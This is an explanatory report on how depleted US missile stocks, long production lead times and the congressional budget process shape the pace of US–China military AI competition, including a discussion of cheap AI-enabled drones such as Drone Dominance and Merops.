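# How weapons supply and defence budgets affect the pace of military AI competition

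## What would it mean for weapons supply or budgets to change the pace of military AI competition?

Military artificial intelligence is the use of AI by armed forces, both in weapons and in staff work. A small attack drone may carry software that recognises a tank on camera and steers the drone towards it after the pilot has lost the radio link. At a headquarters, a program may sift satellite images and intercepted signals and rank possible targets for an officer to review. Supply staff may use AI to predict which trucks will need spare parts or to draft the plan for moving a brigade.

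Military AI competition is the effort by states that regard each other as possible enemies, above all the United States and China, to develop, adopt and field military AI faster or better than their rivals. Two things limit this effort. Factories can make only so many missiles and drones a year, and defence budgets rise, stall and fall, often for domestic reasons. The production limit became hard to ignore after the 2026 Iran war. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, estimated in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that US stocks of Tomahawk, THAAD and Patriot missiles would take three or more years to recover.

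A shortage of munitions, meaning weapons that can be used only once (missiles, interceptors, shells, one-way attack drones), affects some kinds of military AI more than others. The recognition software on a one-way drone has no effect until somebody builds the drone, and it is destroyed when the drone is used. Target-ranking software still runs when there are no missiles, but apart from side uses, such as telling a commander which roads to avoid, it is useful only if there are munitions to fire at the targets. The spare-parts tool needs no munitions, so it saves the same number of hours during a shortage.

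### Three speeds

"Pace" also needs splitting, because a country's laboratories, its armed forces and its weapons factories can move at quite different speeds.

Capability is what AI systems can do. One way to measure it is to count the months by which one country's best models trail another's on the same tests. Adoption is how far armed forces have worked AI into their daily work, and a usable measure is how much older the systems in ordinary units are than the best available at the time. Fielded numbers are the number of AI-enabled weapons in service, and the measure is deliveries to units per year.

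Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, roughly estimated two of these in an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He supposed that the gap between the leading American and Chinese laboratories was six to 12 months. He thought the US military was "charitably" five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, and maybe ten. If these estimates are even roughly right, the military's lag is several times larger than the gap between the laboratories.

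The number of fielded systems that use AI is hard to measure because it is unclear which systems to include. In *AI and Arms Races*, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) points out that in older arms races one could count battleships, bombers or missiles to see who was ahead, and that AI offers no such count. He lists deployed systems that use some form of AI as one possible substitute. Scharre told Rodriguez that Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones at the front and that people were steering most of them by remote control. A software update could make many of these drones AI-enabled without any new production, so a count of drones gives only an upper bound on the number that use AI.

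### How a store of weapons fills and empties

The missiles a military has in storage are its stock. The missiles that arrive from the factory each month and the missiles that are fired are the flows. Slow production is enough in peacetime, but a war can use up the stock in weeks.

When a factory produces missiles slowly, replacing those used in a war can take years, even if the government immediately orders an increase in output. Suppose a warehouse held 1,000 missiles, a war used 500 of them, and the factory delivers 10 a month. Refilling the warehouse would take 50 months. Now suppose the government signs a contract on the first day to double output, but the extra deliveries don't start for 30 months. The factory would deliver 300 missiles in that time and the remaining 200 over the next 10 months, so the warehouse would be full after 40 months, 10 months sooner than without the contract.

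CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* gives lead times of 25 to 51 months for the most advanced US missiles, so the lead time in that example is not pessimistic. The paper adds that these missiles were designed for performance, not for production at scale.

Surge capacity is the extra output a factory can reach quickly when orders rise. If the imaginary factory had idle machines and could immediately go to just 15 a month, it would refill the warehouse in about 33 months, sooner than the factory that doubled its output late. Official definitions of a surge vary, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, which proposes a time-bound increase in the rate of production or delivery. By any of these definitions, the United States has little surge capacity in missiles. The defence analyst Mark Cancian explained in Federal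 News Network's *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026) that after the Cold War planners expected short regional wars, saw no need for large stocks, and shaped the industry for efficient output at peacetime rates, which leaves no idle machines. *Ukraine, the US Defense Industrial Base*, an article from the US National Defense University, lists obstacles besides floor space, including obsolete parts, materials that take a long time to obtain, and bottlenecks among suppliers whom the Pentagon often cannot see.

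### How money reaches an American weapons factory

Suppose the Pentagon wants to double its purchases of an attack drone in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

The president first sends Congress a budget request, normally by early February, according to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026). The request itself provides no money. Congress then usually passes an authorisation act, which sets the terms of a programme and may cap what Congress can later spend on it. The annual defence authorisation act provides no money either, but the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* treats it as an indicator of what members think about funding.

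The drones need an appropriation, a law that lets the department spend a stated sum in a given year. Congress is supposed to finish these laws by 1 October. According to the White House, it has passed all of them on time for three fiscal years since 1977: 1989, 1995 and 1997. When Congress is late, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that continues last year's funding for some weeks or months. The Pentagon has begun 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 under a stopgap or a government shutdown, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. Fiscal 2027 also began under a continuing resolution, which Breaking Defense (2026) reported would run to 11 December.

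The stopgap holds spending level. While it lasts, the Pentagon also cannot start new programmes or raise production rates unless Congress writes in an exception, called an anomaly. The doubled drone order is therefore delayed, even if nobody in Congress opposes it.

Ordinary spending bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a blocking minority. A process called reconciliation avoids this by requiring only a simple majority, so a united governing party can pass a bill alone. Republicans used it in July 2025 to give defence about $157 billion, by CSIS's count, to be committed by the end of fiscal 2029. In budget tables, this money appears as "mandatory" and yearly appropriations appear as "discretionary". The reconciliation money is a one-time sum that a continuing resolution does not renew.

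No drone is ordered until the last step, the obligation, which is a legally binding commitment to pay. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives the example of the Pentagon signing a contract for equipment. In 2026 the Pentagon announced several large "framework agreements" with missile makers, but NOTUS's *Trump Wants to Scale Up Munitions Production* explained that these were not contracts, and that the government could not sign contracts until Congress had provided the money. Money can also sit unused after Congress has provided it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* complains that almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had obligated only half the funds.

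The lead time starts only when the contract is signed. beSpacific's *Status of key US Munitions* reprints a CSIS breakdown that divides the full wait into three stages: from appropriation to contract, from contract to first delivery, and from the first delivery of a batch to the last. More or earlier funding can shorten the first stage, but it does much less for the other two once a factory is at capacity. That is why CSIS could write of missile stocks, in a passage quoted in PBS's *U.S. will need years to replenish stockpiles of advanced weapons*, that "the problem today isn't money; it's time". For a weapon that idle workshops could start making next month, the main constraint would be money rather than time.

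### Scharre's case for an "adoption competition"

All this would matter less if the rivals were not spending against each other on AI, and Scharre argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that they are not. He uses a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, in which an arms race requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at once, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic factors. Under this definition, normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and sometimes reaches 20 or 25 per cent.

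Scharre contrasted that with a Bloomberg Government estimate of $5 billion for AI-related research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a Pentagon budget of over $700 billion. In October 2025 he told Rodriguez the share was about 1 per cent, again citing a Bloomberg estimate, which he dated to "a couple years ago". He said the Pentagon has no good figure of its own. He concluded that AI was "not even a priority" for the department, whose first priority, judged by its spending, was the Joint Strike Fighter.

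Scharre instead sees an "adoption competition". He expects both countries to have roughly the same technology, so a one-year lead in the laboratory does not help an armed force that is five years behind in adopting it. The advantage goes to whichever military first works out how to use the tools, which depends on how it organises itself and whether it rewards experiment. He does not claim to know which side that favours.

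The spending figure supports somewhat less than Scharre concludes from it. It shows that AI was not driving the Pentagon's budget when Bloomberg counted, but not that AI spending was growing at an ordinary rate. Wallace's test is about growth, and spending that makes up 1 per cent of a budget could double in a year and barely change the total. The figure also leaves out most of the money behind AI capability, which comes from private firms, as Scharre himself noted in 2021. It is also old. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone, nearly 4 per cent of the $1.45 trillion request in the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). However, Congress may not appropriate that amount, and money for autonomous weapons pays for airframes and motors as well as AI.

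Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins". Scharre rejects the word "race", but Hegseth is talking about how fast the armed forces adopt AI, and on that the two men are closer than their words suggest. If Scharre is right about adoption, a budget limit could still matter a good deal by delaying trials, training and first purchases, and hardly at all by capping a large AI budget.

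### Brake, spur or diversion

Limits on weapons supply or budgets could slow military AI competition, because AI-enabled weapons come out of factories and armed forces pay for software and trials from the same budgets that buy missiles. Laura Taylor-Kale, in *America's Arsenal Problem*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that uneven appropriations "severely hamper production planning" and that smaller suppliers are the most exposed. Conversely, the London institute Chatham House (2026) finds that investment in dual-use defence AI and its deployment are accelerating worldwide amid high defence spending. The case that limits slow competition would be stronger if adoption and deliveries fell when funding stalled and recovered when it returned, while the rivalry itself stayed the same. A particularly good test would compare programmes stuck under a continuing resolution with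 similar ones for which Congress had written an exception.

Weapons shortages could also speed up military AI competition. An armed force with few missiles has more reason to want software that avoids wasting them, or cheap guided drones to use instead. Taylor-Kale makes this argument too, concluding from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that the United States needs more low-cost weapons such as AI-enabled drones. CSIS's *Reindustrialization and Great Power Competition* argues that low US stocks change how long adversaries think the United States could keep fighting. A rival that sees an opening might then speed up its own programmes. Evidence that shortages have these effects would be AI efforts that grow after a shortage begins, and grow most where it is worst. A drone programme that was already expanding before missiles ran low would be weak evidence.

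The remaining possibility is diversion, in which the competition moves to whatever is not scarce, such as from missiles to drones or from weapons to headquarters software. Some measures of the competition would then rise and others fall, while total effort stayed about the same. The 2027 budget may provide an example. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* reports that without the reconciliation money, planners will have to choose between high-end weapons and low-cost drones. The smaller budget would shift the force towards AI-enabled weapons if they protect the drones, but slow the fielding of those weapons if they protect the high-end ones.

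Spur and diversion are easy to confuse because either could lead to more drones after a missile shortage. The difference is whether the drones were bought with new funds, which adds to the competition, or with money from closing a missile production line, which only shifts it. The effect of a shortage may also depend on what is measured. A shortage could limit the number of systems fielded, speed up adoption, and leave capability unchanged because commercial laboratories are funding it. A limit that binds only one state first changes who is ahead, and its effect on the pace then depends on whether the other state eases off or keeps going.

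## How depleted are missile stocks, and why does refilling them take years?

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The first campaign, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury, lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire in April. By late July, US and Iranian forces were fighting again. The US military keeps the size of its missile stocks secret, so the public figures are estimates. The most widely cited ones come from Mark Cancian and Chris Park of CSIS.

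For CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, Cancian and Park added up the missiles that Pentagon budget documents list as delivered since fiscal 2005, assuming a 20-year shelf life. They subtracted 5 per cent for training and testing, then the missiles that US forces had fired in earlier campaigns or given to Ukraine. To estimate use against Iran, they combined Pentagon figures with data from the Gulf states, the list of US forces in the region and how those forces had fought in the past. For the Tomahawk and the JASSM, they relied on numbers that officials had reportedly shared with newspapers.

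They covered seven types of missile. Patriot and THAAD interceptors shoot down ballistic missiles from the ground, and the SM-3 and SM-6 do similar work from ships. The other three hit distant targets on land: the Tomahawk from ships and submarines, the JASSM from aircraft, and the Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) from army launchers.

The table shows the five missile types with the clearest public figures. Most of the estimates of stocks and use come from CSIS, and *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) and Small Wars Journal (2026) repeat them. The range for the prewar Tomahawk stock comes from the Washington Post. Herb Scribner (2026) cites it alongside CSIS's refill dates in *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions*.

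| Missile | Estimated stock before the war | Estimated use in the 39 days | Expected return to prewar stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot (PAC-3) | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | mid-2029 |
| THAAD | about 360 | 190–290 | mid- to late 2029 |
| Tomahawk | 3,100–4,500 | more than 1,000 | late 2030 to early 2031 |
| JASSM | 4,400 | more than 1,100 | within about a year |
| PrSM | 90 | 40–70 | late 2026 |

The United States has used about a third of its stock of ship-launched interceptors, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. CSIS expects the stock to recover by early 2029.

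These estimates can change considerably. In April, CSIS's figures implied that between 70 and 170 THAAD interceptors were left. In late July, after more fighting, Park put the number at about 250 in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, and Scribner gives a prewar stock of about 450 instead of 360. Deliveries probably explain much of the change. Older budget documents showed no THAAD deliveries to the United States between August 2023 and April 2027, but newer ones showed interceptors already arriving, apparently because the Pentagon had moved its own orders ahead of allies' orders. The Patriot estimate fell to fewer than 1,000 by late July.

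*The American Military's Center of Gravity*, a report by the Washington watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives its own middle estimate of 553 Tomahawks fired, little more than half the number that officials reportedly gave. Its "burn rate" of 478 per cent for the Tomahawk compares missiles fired with missiles probably delivered since 2022. Most of the stock is older than that, so the rate does not measure how much of the total stock was fired. Still, POGO and CSIS agree that the war put heavy pressure on Patriot, THAAD and Tomahawk stocks.

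### The administration's denial

President Trump denies that stocks are low. Scribner reported that on 3 September 2026 he wrote that reports of low stocks "are actually treasonous" and that the country had "virtually unlimited amounts of Mid to High Grade Ammunition". Hegseth, the defence secretary, has also played down the shortage, though he has said that replacing the missiles will take "months and years", depending on the weapon.

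The administration's actions suggest that US missile stocks are limited. According to James Lindsay in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026), the Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and a shortage of interceptors reportedly led Trump in July to call off a major attack on Iran. The administration has also asked Congress for $95 billion for munitions in fiscal 2027 and another $21 billion in a special request for the war, according to Park.

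Trump is partly right about cheaper weapons. The United States has plenty of ordinary bombs with guidance kits, and CSIS calculates that one costing less than $100,000 delivers the same 1,000-pound payload as a JASSM costing $2.6 million. But the aircraft has to fly much closer to the target. US forces could do this over Iran once they had destroyed the air defences, and they switched to the cheaper bombs after the first days. China's air defences are much stronger. There is also no good cheap substitute for Patriot and THAAD for stopping ballistic missiles.

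CSIS also concluded that the United States had enough missiles for any plausible course of the Iran war, partly because Iran's fire dropped quickly. Within a week, Iran's drone launches fell by 83 per cent and its ballistic missile launches by 90 per cent. The shortage therefore matters mainly for a second war, especially one against China. Many analysts already thought US stocks were too small for a war with China before 2026. *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026), a November update, still describes some stocks as in good shape and a few as critically short.

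### How soon could Tomahawks come back?

Even a large order for Tomahawk missiles adds little to stocks at first, because new missiles have a lead time of 34 months. US forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks. Their maker, RTX, has recently built fewer than 200 a year because the Navy ordered an average of only 86 a year over the past decade, according to CSIS. RTX now plans to raise its capacity to more than 1,000 a year.

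Suppose a factory that delivers 200 Tomahawks a year has to replace 1,000. At that rate, it would need 60 months. If the Pentagon signs a contract today and deliveries jump to 1,000 a year after 34 months, the factory will have delivered about 567 missiles by then. The remaining 433 will take about five more months, so all 1,000 will be replaced after about 39 months. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

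| Assumption | Months until 1,000 are replaced |
|---|---|
| Output stays at 200 a year | 60 |
| 1,000 a year from month 34 | 39 |
| The same, but with the contract signed a year later | 49 |
| 2,000 a year from month 34 | 37 |
| 1,000 a year from month 24 | 31 |
| 1,000 a year from month 34, with 400 of the missiles going to Japan | 44 |

Doubling the new capacity saves less than three months, because the factory will have replaced more than half of the missiles before that capacity is ready. Cutting ten months from the lead time saves eight months. The extra capacity matters more once the missiles have been replaced, when the stock can grow five times as fast as before.

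A real factory would not jump from 200 to 1,000 in a single month, and the order may come late. CSIS projected in May that the Tomahawks in the 2027 budget request would not start to arrive until March 2030. In August the Pentagon signed a $22.9 billion contract with RTX to speed up production, according to CSIS. If the 34 months run from that date, the first extra missiles could arrive in mid-2029. Japan has ordered 400 Tomahawks and has reportedly heard that it may have to wait.

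In the military AI competition, this shortage limits how many missiles the US can field until about the end of the decade. An AI upgrade might make each remaining missile more useful, but it can't replace the ones US forces have fired.

### Where a missile order waits

CSIS forecasts that the last of the JASSMs in the 2027 budget will arrive 53 months after the fiscal year starts. It expects the Pentagon to sign the contract six months into the year, the first missile to arrive 36 months later, and the last one 11 months after that. Quicker paperwork could save some of the first six months, but the other 47 depend on factories.

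First deliveries used to take about 24 months from the contract, according to CSIS, but have taken 36 months or more since orders outgrew capacity. Roughly a third of the current wait may therefore come from the backlog, which new factories and machines could eventually clear. The rest is the time it takes to get the parts, assemble them and test the missile.

A solid rocket motor is a case full of rubbery propellant. Workers mix the propellant, pour it into the case, leave it to harden for days and then X-ray it for cracks. A company can add mixers and casting pits, but the buildings must stand far apart in case one explodes, and the company must show that each new line makes safe motors. Few companies make these motors in the United States, and there is little commercial demand to support others. By one estimate, they depend on 1,000 smaller suppliers of materials and parts. L3Harris, one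 of the motor makers, has pledged more than $1 billion to expand a site in Virginia.

Workers have to fill warheads with explosives and inspect them in buildings designed for the risk of an explosion, so a manufacturer can't rent an empty warehouse and start. Funding can pay for new buildings, but the permits, construction and safety trials still take time.

A missile's seeker is the sensor in its nose that finds the target. It depends on electronics that go out of production long before the missile does. A programme office that expects this can buy a lifetime supply of a chip before production ends. If it misses the last order, engineers have to redesign the part and test it again, however large the budget is.

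**Castings and other metal parts.** Missile bodies, fins and housings need special tooling, and a new plant can fail even when its product is simple. TWZ's *New 500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* reports an inspector general's finding that a new $500 million plant in Mesquite had not made a single steel body for a 155-millimetre artillery shell, a part much simpler than anything in a Patriot interceptor. US shell output rose from 14,000 to 36,000 a month by March 2026, but the goal was 100,000 a month by October 2025.

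Missile test equipment is specialised, slow to build and expensive to maintain when a production line is idle. If a factory doubles its output of parts without adding test stations, unfinished missiles pile up at the testing stage instead.

Final assembly of some missiles still takes a lot of skilled handwork. Extra shifts help where a factory has spare machines and can find the workers, but Cancian told Federal News Network that very high production levels also require new facilities. Lockheed Martin's THAAD interceptor plant is already producing its maximum of 96 a year, according to CSIS. By contrast, Lockheed makes about 650 PAC-3 MSEs, the newest Patriot interceptor, a year, although its existing tools and buildings could in principle handle 2,000. It doesn't expect to reach 2,000 until 2030, which suggests that a shortage of parts or workers is limiting production.

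A factory can finish missiles only as fast as the scarcest part arrives. If it receives motors for only 50 missiles in a month, it can finish only 50, however many seekers it has in stock. Often there is no second supplier to make up the shortfall. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Bryce Loidolt, 2025) cites a Pentagon study of 35 important munitions from the 2010s, which found that 98 per cent of the critical components in the second and third tiers of the supply chain had a single or sole source. The *Munitions Report* (2026) from JINSA, a think tank that advocates a strong US defence, also says that "simply placing more orders" won't overcome the limits of workforce, suppliers and plant. POGO reports that Tomahawk funding rises from $257 million to $3 billion in the 2027 request, while the time from contract to the end of the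 batch stays at 47 months.

### Which production lines sped up after 2022?

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was an earlier test of how quickly money can increase US missile production. Loidolt, a researcher at the US National Defense University, compared four missiles that the United States sent to Ukraine before 2024 and that officials or manufacturers wanted to produce faster. He looked at purchases and production rates for each missile from 2002 to 2024. The Army manages all four, so differences between the military services can't explain the results.

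| Missile | Purchases before the invasion | Change in production, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE (air defence) | More than 1,000 bought by the Army, 2015–2021 | up more than 100% |
| GMLRS (guided artillery rocket) | More than 26,000 bought by the Army and foreign partners, 2017–2021 | up 40% |
| Javelin (anti-tank) | Barely enough orders to keep the line going | up 14% |
| Stinger (shoulder-fired anti-aircraft) | None bought by the United States for 18 years | stagnated |

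The government secured funding and signed contracts quickly in all four cases. For the Stinger, it issued a first order within 20 days of getting the funds and had awarded $624 million by the end of May 2022. But parts of the seeker were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them, and most of the people who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. The manufacturer had hoped to restart production in 2023, but later estimates put the first deliveries in mid-2026 at the earliest.

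Javelin's production line was still running, but its motor supplier had trouble getting materials, and the factory lacked workers, tools and test equipment. Javelin's maximum production rate fell after the invasion. The maker of GMLRS had begun to set up a second source of rocket motors by 2021, and the programme had bought lifetime supplies of some chips, but it still ran short of motors. The maker of the PAC-3 MSE began expanding its factory in 2019 and finished in late 2022, just as demand rose.

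Loidolt concludes that purchases and investments made before the crisis, not the emergency money, explain which production lines sped up. The Stinger and PAC-3 cases support him well, because Stinger production lacked parts while PAC-3 production had a new building. After an exercise in the early 1980s, the Pentagon had similarly concluded that a six-month surge would barely raise output.

His study has two weaknesses. The manufacturer had already planned to make more PAC-3 interceptors, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of earlier purchases from that of the earlier decision to expand. The comparison also stops in 2024, less than three years after the invasion. With lead times of two or three years, there had hardly been time to deliver missiles funded in 2022. Loidolt acknowledges that the emergency investments may still raise output later.

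That matters for the current expansion, because the Pentagon is now spending much more, and with long-term contracts.

### Larger factories, but no overall plan

In January and February 2026, before the war with Iran began, the Pentagon reached framework agreements to increase production of five of the seven missiles. Lockheed Martin agreed to raise its annual capacity for PAC-3 MSEs from about 600 to 2,000 by 2030, and for THAAD interceptors from 96 to 400 over seven years. RTX set targets of more than 1,000 Tomahawks and more than 500 SM-6s a year, and agreed to make more SM-3s. An agreement to quadruple PrSM capacity followed in March. Most of these deals came before the war, so the planned increase is not simply a reaction to the missiles fired at Iran.

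By August the Pentagon had signed contracts for some of the promised capacity, worth up to $58.6 billion for PAC-3 MSE and up to $35 billion for THAAD. According to CSIS, publicly traded companies with framework agreements reported investing 31 per cent more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before, although the total includes non-defence work at several of them.

A capacity target is the number of missiles a factory could build if it had the orders, parts and staff. Foreign buyers will also take some of the output. About half of today's PAC-3 MSE production goes to allies and partners, so if that share held, a factory making 2,000 a year would add only about 1,000 to US stocks. Much of the 2027 missile money also depends on a bill that Congress may not pass. *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington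 think tank, calls even the large increase in the request "necessary but insufficient".

Production of all these missiles is expanding at once, so if the same company makes motors for several of them, somebody has to decide which missile gets the next batch. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in November 2026 that nobody has that job for munitions as a whole. According to its report *DOD Munitions*, the Pentagon has no overall plan connecting production and funding to the number of weapons it needs, and no office in charge of fixing the shortages.

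Pentagon officials told the auditors that without a plan they can end up reacting to world events. For example, the Army increased production of 155-millimetre shells to make up for shortages that deliveries to allies had worsened, but it did not base the increase on the military's total requirement. This approach risks overstocking some munitions while leaving others in short supply.

The auditors also found that the Pentagon had not regularly checked its central munitions database against the military services' records, so even senior officials who can see the secret stock figures may be working with poor data. Pentagon officials largely agreed with the recommendations, according to *The military lacks an 'overarching plan' to improve munition stockpiles* (Lawrence, 2026). A plan wouldn't reduce the time propellant takes to harden, but it could keep the Pentagon from using scarce motors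 and test time on the wrong missile.

### Do China and Russia face the same limit?

The limit affects America's partners because they buy from the same factories. It affects Japan's Tomahawk purchase, and Ukraine, the Gulf states and Switzerland are all in the queue for Patriots. Switzerland has threatened to buy a different system if its delivery is delayed.

China and Russia publish nothing like the Pentagon's delivery schedules, so outsiders have to estimate their output from wreckage, satellite images of factories and intelligence leaks. CSIS says China has thousands of missiles that threaten US and allied forces in the western Pacific, but gives no figure for annual production. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so its stock is presumably intact. In the first weeks of a war, that stock would matter more than the rate of production.

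Russia is in nearly the opposite position. It has been firing missiles at Ukraine since 2022 and can't keep firing many more than it makes or imports. Its average rate of fire is therefore a rough guide to its supply, but is little help in estimating how many missiles it holds back for a war with NATO.

Some of the American delays should exist everywhere, since propellant takes time to harden and seekers need chips in any country. Other delays come from American choices, such as running missile factories without spare capacity after the Cold War. If Loidolt's result holds outside the United States, a country that kept ordering missiles before a crisis should be able to expand production faster during one. China has been building up its missile force for decades, which would give it an advantage. But that is a guess based on four American weapons, and Chinese factories may have bottlenecks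 that outsiders can't see.

If China's output is less constrained, the next three or four years favour it in missiles. CSIS calls this period a "window of vulnerability", but thinks China may still hold back because US forces have just shown their skill in battle and China's have no recent combat experience. Whether it does depends on how China's leaders weigh skill against numbers, which missile counts don't show.

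## Does a shortage of missiles push armed forces towards AI-enabled weapons?

Replacing the missiles that US forces fired at Iran will take until about the end of the decade. The economic theory of induced innovation suggests what armed forces might do in the meantime. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, people put more effort into inventing methods that need less of it. For example, if wages rise and the price of machines doesn't, engineers work on machines that save labour.

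A shortage of expensive missiles should push armed forces towards AI, because they can save missiles by using cheap weapons with some autonomy. Autonomy here means the ability to navigate, find or strike a target without continuous human control. A small drone without it needs a pilot and a radio link until it hits, and an enemy can jam the link.

The economist W. E. G. Salter argued against Hicks in 1960 that a firm wants to cut its total costs and doesn't care which cost it cuts. By that reasoning, a cheaper way to destroy a radar would appeal to the Pentagon even if it had plenty of missiles. The objection is weaker for missiles than for labour, though, because for the next few years the Pentagon can't get many more of some missiles, whatever it pays.

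A missile shortage gives armed forces a reason to buy cheap weapons that factories can make quickly, but it gives them a reason to add AI only if those weapons work badly without it. AI helps a remotely piloted drone when jamming cuts the radio link or when there are too few trained pilots. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates has no pilot for AI to replace, so a shortage could lead armed forces to stockpile cheap weapons that contain hardly any AI.

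### Shells and drones in Ukraine

The best example of scarcity changing how an army fights comes from Ukraine, which was short of artillery shells. In 2022 Russian forces were firing 40,000 to 60,000 rounds a day, according to the KSE Institute (2025), the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, while Ukraine could fire only 5,000 to 7,000. To make up the difference, Ukraine needed large numbers of a cheap weapon, and it turned to small attack drones.

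Human pilots steered nearly all of those drones at first. The pressure to automate them came more from jamming and a shortage of soldiers than from a shortage of missiles. Ukraine's leaders see drones as a possible answer to the army's lack of manpower, according to OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw. If software can fly the last few hundred metres, a pilot needs less training and loses fewer drones to jamming.

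Russia does not fit the scarcity argument well, because it put AI into its attack drones without a shell shortage on the scale of Ukraine's. In 2022 it had roughly six to 12 times as many shells to fire as Ukraine. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) points out that Russia's Lancet drones carry Nvidia computer modules that recognise targets in the final phase of flight. Even so, Ukraine's shortage probably made it adopt drones sooner and in greater numbers.

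Drones haven't replaced shells either. Both armies are still using hundreds of thousands of artillery rounds, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Buy Our Way Out*.

Armed forces that run short of munitions also have simpler and quicker options than developing a new weapon. Loidolt describes how the US Army ordered its units in Korea to ration ammunition in 1952, and how the Pentagon converted nuclear-armed cruise missiles to help cover a shortage during the 1999 air war over Kosovo. The switch to guided bombs over Iran was another stopgap.

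### What the Pentagon is buying, and how much AI is in it

The Pentagon is now buying or planning to buy cheap weapons in very large numbers. Most of the figures in the table come from CSIS, which counts munitions as cheap if they cost less than $600,000 each.

| Weapon | Quantity and date | Price each | What AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance (small attack drones) | 30,000 on order and 60,000 more planned; goal of over 200,000 by the end of 2027 | $5,000 at first, with a target of about $3,000 | Varies by model; may guide the last part of the flight |
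| LCCM (ground-launched cruise missiles) | About 10,000 by the start of 2030 | Under $600,000 | Optional; the missile can fly a planned route without it |
| FAMM (air-launched cruise missiles) | More than 27,000 in requests over five years | Under $600,000 | Optional, as for LCCM |
| LUCAS (long-range attack drone) | Small numbers in service | $35,000–$55,000 | Little or none in the basic design |
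| Merops (interceptor drone) | 13,000 bought by April 2026 | Under $10,000 | Helps find and hit the enemy drone |

Drone Dominance is the largest programme by number of drones. Companies bring their drones to contests called Gauntlets, military operators fly them, and the winners get orders. The original plan was to buy about 340,000 drones over two years, with the price of each falling from $5,000 to $2,300, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. The official goal is now more than 200,000 drones, and the target price has risen to about $3,000. CSIS still uses the 340,000 figure.

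The first Gauntlet contest led to an order for 30,000 drones, but a shortage of components slowed deliveries (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). The second tested 23 models from 19 companies over 1,858 flights. All 11 models in its long-distance test reached 15 kilometres (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*), whereas only 24 per cent of the drones in the first contest had reached 10 kilometres.

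The Pentagon describes all of these drones as "artificial intelligence-enabled", in a statement reprinted in Eurasia Review's *U.S. Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. That could mean software that locks onto a tank after the pilot has pointed it out and can then finish the attack by itself, or software that only keeps the drone steady in the wind.

The cruise missiles are cheap mainly because they have simpler airframes and engines. Nobody steers a cruise missile in flight, so in a loose sense all of them are autonomous, and have been for decades. In the 1980s, the Tomahawk checked its position against stored pictures of the ground. More advanced software could let a group of cheap missiles divide up a set of targets, but the military could add it later.

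The LUCAS drone is a copy of the Iranian Shahed-136, whose basic version uses satellite navigation to reach coordinates entered before launch, which doesn't require AI. Some expensive missiles have much more autonomy. The LRASM, an anti-ship relative of the JASSM, can use its own sensors to pick one ship out of a group. If the Pentagon bought LUCAS drones instead of LRASMs, it would have more weapons, but each would use less AI.

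Merops, a small drone that hunts other drones, comes closest to what Hicks's idea predicts, because it puts AI to real use in a cheap substitute for a scarce missile. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Steckler, 2026), calls the system "AI-powered" in a picture caption. Before such interceptors were available, US forces fired air-to-air missiles worth more than $1 million each at Iranian-made drones that cost $50,000 (CNAS, 2025). All 13,000 Merops drones together cost less than $130 million, which would have bought fewer than 130 of those missiles.

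### The turn to cheap drones began before the war

Most programmes for cheap autonomous weapons began before the missile shortage became acute. If the shortage had caused the turn to these weapons, the programmes should have started or grown after that point.

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator Initiative, a Pentagon plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The stated reason was China's advantage in numbers. By the August 2025 deadline, the military had received only hundreds of systems. Late that year the Pentagon moved the work to a successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. *Out of Ammo*, a Council on Foreign Relations report (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026), still credits Replicator with opening a path for later programmes. That seems fair, but it also means the path was open two and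 a half years before the war with Iran.

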